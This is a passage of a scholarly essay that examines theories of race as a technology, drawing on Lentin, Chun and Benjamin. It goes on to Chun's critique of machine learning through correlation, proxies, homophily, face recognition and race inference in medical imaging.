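Lentin acknowledges another difficulty with her definition. She quotes the sociologist Sivamohan Valluvan, who suggests that nativists can produce comparable exclusions where whiteness matters less. She replies that European rule has shaped those places too. In *Race After Representation*, Goding-Doty and Hu discuss a definition that keeps the colonial history without naming a single goal. It describes race as changing how bodies can affect one another "according to colonial taxonomy". This seems preferable, because it leaves open whether people could ever use the categories against those who made them.

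Lentin also misquotes Chun. In the 2009 text, Chun writes that technology, for Heidegger, makes essential "that which endures". Lentin writes "ensues" instead, and takes the sentence to mean that a technology's effects matter more than its origin. She dates Chun's essay to 2012, but the page numbers she gives for nearby quotations, 20 and 21, belong to the 2009 version, so the word is unlikely to come from the later chapter. "Endures" also fits Heidegger, who denied that enframing was an essence "in the sense of a genus" and was looking for something that lasts. Lentin's interpretation of the sentence depends on the wrong word, but she supports her larger claim that race keeps adapting independently, with the work of Stoler and the historian Patrick Wolfe.

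### Benjamin and the New Jim Code

Benjamin (2019), in *Race After Technology*, combines the two positions. She calls race a technology designed "to separate, stratify, and sanctify" injustice, but one that people also "routinely reimagine and redeploy to their own ends". Note 70 to her introduction cites Coleman and Chun, both from 2009, without discussing either. In her 2016 essay, Benjamin cited Coleman but not Chun, and distanced herself somewhat from Coleman's approach. Coleman wanted to disconnect race from biology and genetics, whereas Benjamin was studying how scientists and engineers keep remaking racial categories, often in the name of helping people.

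Most of Benjamin's examples are about stratifying. She coined the term "New Jim Code" for new technologies that people promote and see as more objective or progressive than earlier discriminatory systems, but that reproduce existing inequities. The name adapts Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, a book about mass imprisonment, and refers to the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South. One example is California's database of gang members. Auditors found that 87 per cent of the people in it were Black or Latino and that it included babies under one, some listed as having described themselves as gang members.

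A rule can affect racial groups differently without mentioning race. The Trump administration proposed making people work in return for Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor, and some states planned to exempt areas of high unemployment. Black residents of poor city districts would mostly not have qualified, because wealthy suburbs nearby lowered the unemployment rate for the whole area. The exemption would mainly have helped rural white people. Southern legislators had used place in a similar way when they assigned passengers to separate railway cars, although they named race openly.

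Benjamin has fewer examples of people redeploying race, and the best is about names. During the Black Power movement, many African Americans took African or Arabic names in opposition to white supremacy. They were using a racial marker for their own purposes, but they could not decide how employers would respond to it. Benjamin cites a hiring study in which applicants with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than otherwise identical applicants with Black-sounding names. That supports Chun's warning that nobody can reformulate race by a private decision.

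### Counting by race to enforce civil rights

A useful test of the dispute, though not one that these authors propose, is the racial statistics that governments collect to enforce civil-rights law.

The Duke Power Company once restricted Black workers at a North Carolina power station to the lowest-paid department. It later introduced requirements for better jobs that did not mention race: a high-school diploma or passing scores on aptitude tests. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company because these requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. The Court cited the 1960 census, which recorded that 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. If the census had not counted people by race, the workers would have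 found it much harder to show the effect of the diploma rule.

The court opened better jobs to Black workers using the same two categories that Duke Power had used to keep them out. This is a clear case of making race do something different, and it contradicts Lentin's statement that race has never freed anyone, unless it falls under her concession about resistance. It also suggests that abandoning the categories, as Gilroy wanted, would have a drawback. The French state does not count its citizens by race, but when researchers repeated the hiring study in France, they found that applicants with Christian-sounding names had a similar advantage over those with Muslim-sounding names. Employers were sorting people without official categories, and the researchers had to sort names into groups themselves to detect the discrimination.

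Lentin could fairly reply that such statistics only repair damage caused by race. Nobody would need them in a society without racial discrimination, and they fall far short of Coleman's hope that race could become an object of "delight". They are also dangerous. Benjamin quotes the historian Khalil Muhammad on the "racial statistics" of the nineteenth century, which social scientists used to make Black criminality a measure of Black inferiority. Those social scientists blamed differences between groups on the people they had counted, whereas *Griggs* directed courts to examine the employer's rules. Coleman is right that it matters who uses race as a tool, but in this case the users are courts and legislatures.

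The Duke Power example does not support Chun's argument from Heidegger. The census helped the workers there even though it turns each person into an entry in a column, which is much closer to standing reserve than to poiesis.

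## From the essay to Chun's account of machine learning

Chun's 2009 essay does not discuss machine learning, in which programs find patterns in past examples and apply them to new cases, so it would be an overstatement to say that it anticipates her later work on the subject. It mentions automated face recognition only when summarizing Nakamura's article on *24*, a television thriller about counter-terrorism. In Nakamura's reading, only spectacular surveillance technology can tell the loyal American from the hidden terrorist. Chun adds that the series treats both West and East Asians as suspects, so the machines seem to justify racial profiling. These machines are fictional and their success is scripted, and Chun does not ask how a real one would classify a face.

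In *Discriminating Data*, Chun (2021) turns to real systems and argues that their designers built old forms of segregation into their methods as well as their data. In the introduction, *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, she names Nakamura, Keeling and Benjamin among the writers whose concerns she shares. The introduction's main text does not mention the 2009 essay. The clearest connection is that Chun wants to stop debating whether proxies are good or bad and ask "What do proxies do?", which is how she had approached race. She also returns to *Neuromancer* and its Orientalist cyberspace, a subject she had added to the chapter version of the essay.

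*Programmed Visions* falls between the essay and *Discriminating Data*. Its planned subtitle included "DNA, Race", but those words were dropped before publication. Public Seminar's *Wendy Chun on Software and the Machine* (2015) treats it mainly as a book about software as an analogy for ideology. Some of the earlier plan survived. In the publisher's description, Penguin Random House's *Programmed Visions*, software is a metaphor for anything people believe is invisible but has visible effects, including genetics. This resembles the mapping tool, which also links something visible to something hidden. The description also mentions attempts to shape "a future based on past data", which became the central complaint of *Discriminating Data*. The NEXT describes an online archive, also called "Programmed Visions", in which race and eugenics are more prominent and which includes a passage from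 Stoler.

### Correlation and an invented lender

Chun's case against machine learning begins with correlation. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The top line multiplies each person's distance from the average on one quantity by their distance from the average on the other, then adds the results. The bottom line scales the total by how widely the two quantities are spread.

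An invented town has two groups of 100 people. Ninety of the first group and ten of the second live in the north, and everyone else lives in the south. The first group is scored as 1 and the second as 0, and north is scored as 1 and south as 0. Both averages are 0.5, so everyone is 0.5 above or below average on both scores. For 180 people the two distances from the average have the same sign and multiply to 0.25, and for the other 20 they multiply to −0.25. The top line of the correlation formula comes to 45 − 5 = 40 and the bottom line to 50, so group and address correlate at 0.8.

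A lender that approves only northern addresses will approve 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Deleting any record of race from its files would not change these rates, because address is a good proxy for race. Chun gives postal codes as an example of how programs can use racial categories without naming them.

### What the eugenic history proves

The statistics in this example have a eugenic history. According to Chun, Francis Galton developed correlation and regression while studying heredity in plants and people, and how to identify criminals. Karl Pearson, after whom the coefficient is named, continued the work. Both men wanted to breed a better population. Chun writes of a better "human crop", which recalls Davenport's metaphor in the essay.

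The connection between the eugenics in the essay and correlation is less direct than this suggests. Galton and Pearson did not share Davenport's belief in separate, unchanging traits. They were biometricians, a rival school that thought traits varied along a continuous curve across a population. *Discriminating Data* explains this difference well. Yet in her introduction Chun claims that eugenics and big data both tie the past to the future through "supposedly eternal, unchanging biological attributes". That describes Davenport's view, but hardly that of an advertiser who studies which pages people like. The idea of a person as a bundle of traits does carry over from the essay, since a program that assesses borrowers also treats each of them as a list of features.

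Historians also disagree about how closely Pearson's statistics and his eugenics were connected. Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, treats them as rival forms of laboratory work, though she quotes a 1906 letter in which Galton asked Pearson to run the Eugenics Office as a branch of the Biometric Laboratory. *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, an essay in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, argues instead that eugenicists built their movement out of correlations. Koopman is more cautious and calls Galton a "complicated predecessor" of today's data politics.

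Even the closest connection would not show that present uses of correlation are eugenic. An auditor who suspected the invented lender of discrimination would calculate the same coefficient of 0.8 and use it as evidence. Chun accepts this in principle, saying that she does not condemn the tools as "inherently eugenicist" and mentioning that statistical analysis of police stops revealed racial discrimination. But she also writes that correlation "contains within it the seeds of manipulation, segregation and misrepresentation", which is hard to reconcile with her refusal to condemn the tools. The history is useful for showing that these methods were never politically neutral, but we can't use it to determine whether a given lender is treating people unfairly.

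### Predicting from a selected past

Chun's stronger argument doesn't depend on Galton. In her view, a correlation predicts well only when later events are made to match "a highly curated past". Developers usually test a program on past cases held back from its training. If the people who made the decisions in those cases were racist, the program will look accurate only if it makes racist predictions too.

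The lender example shows how this happens. Suppose that earlier loan officers approved everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, and that the lender trains a program on their decisions. The program has addresses but no record of group, so it learns to approve people who live in the north. Its decisions match the officers' in 180 cases out of 200, a score of 90 per cent. Now suppose that 80 people in each group would have repaid a loan. A program that approved exactly those 160 people would match the officers in only 100 cases and score 50 per cent, so a lender choosing by this score would reject the better program.

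The lender could improve the program by training it on who repaid instead. But the lender would have repayment records only for people who had received loans, and all of them belong to the first group.

Chun's real example is the "heat list", the Chicago police's record of the roughly 420 people most likely to kill or be killed. When someone was shot, officers counted anyone previously arrested with them as a close tie, however old the arrest was. They did not need to use race, because Chicago is so segregated that people's acquaintances already reflected it. The police visited Robert McDaniel, who had a single misdemeanour conviction, because a childhood friend once arrested with him over marijuana had been shot dead. He feared that the neighbours would now take him for an informer. As Chun reports, a 2016 RAND evaluation found that the list did not reduce homicides, but that people on it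 became nearly three times more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

Chun concludes that correlations "do not simply predict certain actions; they also form them". Beer, in a *Book Review* for the London School of Economics, notes that this is an established position among critics of data. The claim is persuasive about the heat list but not about prediction in general, since a forecast based on past weather does not affect future weather. The danger arises when someone uses a prediction to decide how to treat the people it concerns.

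Her remedy is to treat such programs like climate models. Scientists who predict a rise of two degrees want governments to prevent it, and Chun wants people to read a discriminatory prediction in the same way, as evidence of something to put right. Amazon's abandoned hiring program, which had learned from the company's past appointments to favour men, would then serve as evidence about Amazon's own hiring. This is a good use for a program that nobody relies on, but the comparison fails once a program is in service, because the lender's program itself refuses loans, while a climate model does not cause the warming it predicts. Hayles (2022), in *Approximating Algorithms*, considers seven responses to the problems Chun identifies, starting with the removal of bias, and finds that some expose the limits of others.

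### From segregation to homophily

Chun's later writing on homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like them, is a closer successor to the essay's account of segregation. Network scientists use homophily to predict who will form ties with whom. When a social network such as Facebook suggests friends of friends, it also helps create the ties it predicts.

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the term in print in 1954, in a study of friendship in two American housing projects. Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021), in *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks*, went back to the archive of that study. One project was all white. The other, which Lazarsfeld and Merton called Hilltown, was Addison Terrace in Pittsburgh, where about half the residents were Black. Interviewers asked residents who their three closest friends were, whether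 Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether the two groups got along there. Lazarsfeld and Merton called white residents "liberal" if they answered yes to both questions about race, and "illiberal" if they answered no to both. The "ambivalent" opposed mixed housing but said the two groups got along. Liberals chose liberal friends more often than chance would predict, and illiberals seemed to prefer illiberals. Lazarsfeld and Merton argued from this that shared values draw people together.

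They left out the Black residents' answers, saying that too few illiberal or ambivalent Black residents had friends in the project. Albrecht and colleagues show that they did not apply this standard to white residents. The finding that white illiberals preferred one another by 30 per cent rested on 12 friendships, where chance would have produced 9. The researchers excluded larger counts for Black residents, including 28 friendships in one category and 22 in another. This is the most damaging of the criticisms, because readers can see the double standard without any theory of networks.

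The building plan at Addison Terrace matters just as much. The management housed Black and white families in separate buildings, except for one building where it separated them by floor. Women accounted for three-quarters of the friendships the researchers analysed, and they met most of these friends as neighbours. The shared laundry was the next most common meeting place. Almost all friendships were between residents of the same race, but the management had already decided who would be neighbours, much as Southern legislators had separated railway passengers by race. Treating the friendships as evidence of what residents preferred mistakes a result of segregation for its cause. Albrecht and colleagues find the same mistake in a leading textbook of network science, which presents racially uniform neighbourhoods as an effect of homophily and so leaves out the government policies that kept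 Black families from buying homes.

They are less fair to McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook's well-known review of the research. They accuse the three reviewers of attributing racial divisions to personal choice, but also quote them as calling space "the most basic source of homophily". Their own attempt to picture a more mixed community is also tentative. The records of who named whom are lost, so they assigned friendships at random in a simulation. The diagrams show how many ties the original definition excluded, but they can't show that any of those ties crossed racial lines.

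Some reviewers have confused this history. Galloway, in *Big Bro*, credits Galton and Pearson with developing homophily as well as correlation. He may have been misled by Chun's remark that homophily was "an aspiration" for eugenicists, meaning that they wanted similar people to breed with each other. Wohl, in a review of *Discriminating Data*, writes that people used the homophily studies to justify white flight and segregated housing, but the archival evidence suggests the opposite. Merton signed the social scientists' statement against segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, and critics of segregated neighbourhoods drew on the housing research in the 1950s. If the idea did come to justify segregation, it was only after later scientists had dropped the original qualifications.

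### Machines that read faces

Chun's chapter on face recognition is the closest to the essay's idea of race as a mapping tool. She traces part of the technology to the statistician and eugenicist Ronald Fisher, who developed linear discriminant analysis to separate overlapping populations. The method combines several measurements into one score, weighting them so that the average scores of two groups are far apart relative to the spread within each group. A program can then use a new face's score to assign it to one of the groups. Chun sums this up by saying that before pattern recognition "there was pattern discrimination".

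Her main case is a study in which Wang and Kosinski trained a program to guess from photographs whether white Americans were gay or straight. The program did better than human judges at telling which of two faces belonged to a gay person. The researchers examined 100 images of men and 100 of women to find out which features it was using. These included the jawline, nose, facial hair, eye make-up and grooming. As with race in the essay, a visible mark stood in for a hidden trait, and the researchers explained the link biologically although some of the marks came from habits. They had tested only white faces, assuming that a biological cause would work the same way in every race.

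Real systems also failed in ways that the machines on *24* did not. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly identified 28 of them as criminals. Members of visible minorities made up 39 per cent of those 28 but only 20 per cent of Congress. Better systems may make fewer such errors, but Chun argues that programs that recognise Black faces better "will not solve the problem of discriminatory policing". An accurate system used by a biased police force could even make the problem worse.

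Galloway objects that Chun's position rests on an unexplained moral distinction. She condemns engineers both for ignoring difference and for specifying it in detail, yet she hopes for a world that "resonates with and in difference". He asks how anyone can tell good difference from bad. Chun does not give a rule, and the objection is serious for a writer who wants to replace existing systems. The essay suggests a partial answer, which is to ask what relations a category sets up between people. An auditor who records borrowers' race to check the lender holds the lender to account, while a lender who uses it to refuse loans controls the borrowers. This test distinguishes the two uses without a theory of good difference, though it will not settle cases in which the same record serves both.

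### Race in medical images

Medicine has many such cases. Furiasse's *The Banality of Big Data* (2022) relates Chun's book to medicine, mainly to companies that study the effects of drugs after regulators have approved them. Programs that infer a patient's race from a scan are a harder test of the 2009 essay, although Chun does not make this comparison.

Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported the effect in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). They trained models on X-rays and other scans labelled with patients' self-reported race, and tested them on images from other sources. Their score was the chance that a model would rank a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The obvious explanations were weak, since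 body-mass index alone scored 0.55 and the pattern of disease 0.61. The models also kept much of their ability when the researchers filtered out most of the visible detail.

A program can assign people to racial categories from images in which doctors see no sign of race, which complicates Gilroy's hope that race would lose its power once it was no longer visible. The program's success does not show that the categories are biological, just as the invented lender's success with addresses does not show that the two groups differ by nature. William Lotter (2024) found that part of the racial signal in chest X-rays came from how staff had taken and processed the images. Adjusting for those differences also reduced the models' known tendency to miss disease in underserved groups. Lotter thought many other factors probably contributed, so the result does not rule out differences in the body.

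A model's ability to infer race can affect its diagnoses. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) found that models use demographic information as a shortcut when they classify disease. Correcting for this made the models fairer on data like their training data, but often not on images from elsewhere. In 2025 another team led by Yang compared newer models, trained on images and text together, with qualified radiologists on five sets of chest X-rays. The models missed disease more often in Black patients and in women, and more often still in Black women. They also encoded a good deal of demographic information, though this alone does not prove that the encoding caused the missed diagnoses.

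Chun's question is the right place to start here, because the harm to a patient comes from what a model does with race, whatever race is. But an engineer who has to repair the model also has to find out what the recorded category is tracking, which is a narrower version of the question Chun wanted to set aside. If the signal comes from an X-ray machine's settings, a hospital can standardise them. If some of it comes from bodies, whether through ancestry or the effects of poverty, removing it might also remove information a doctor needs.
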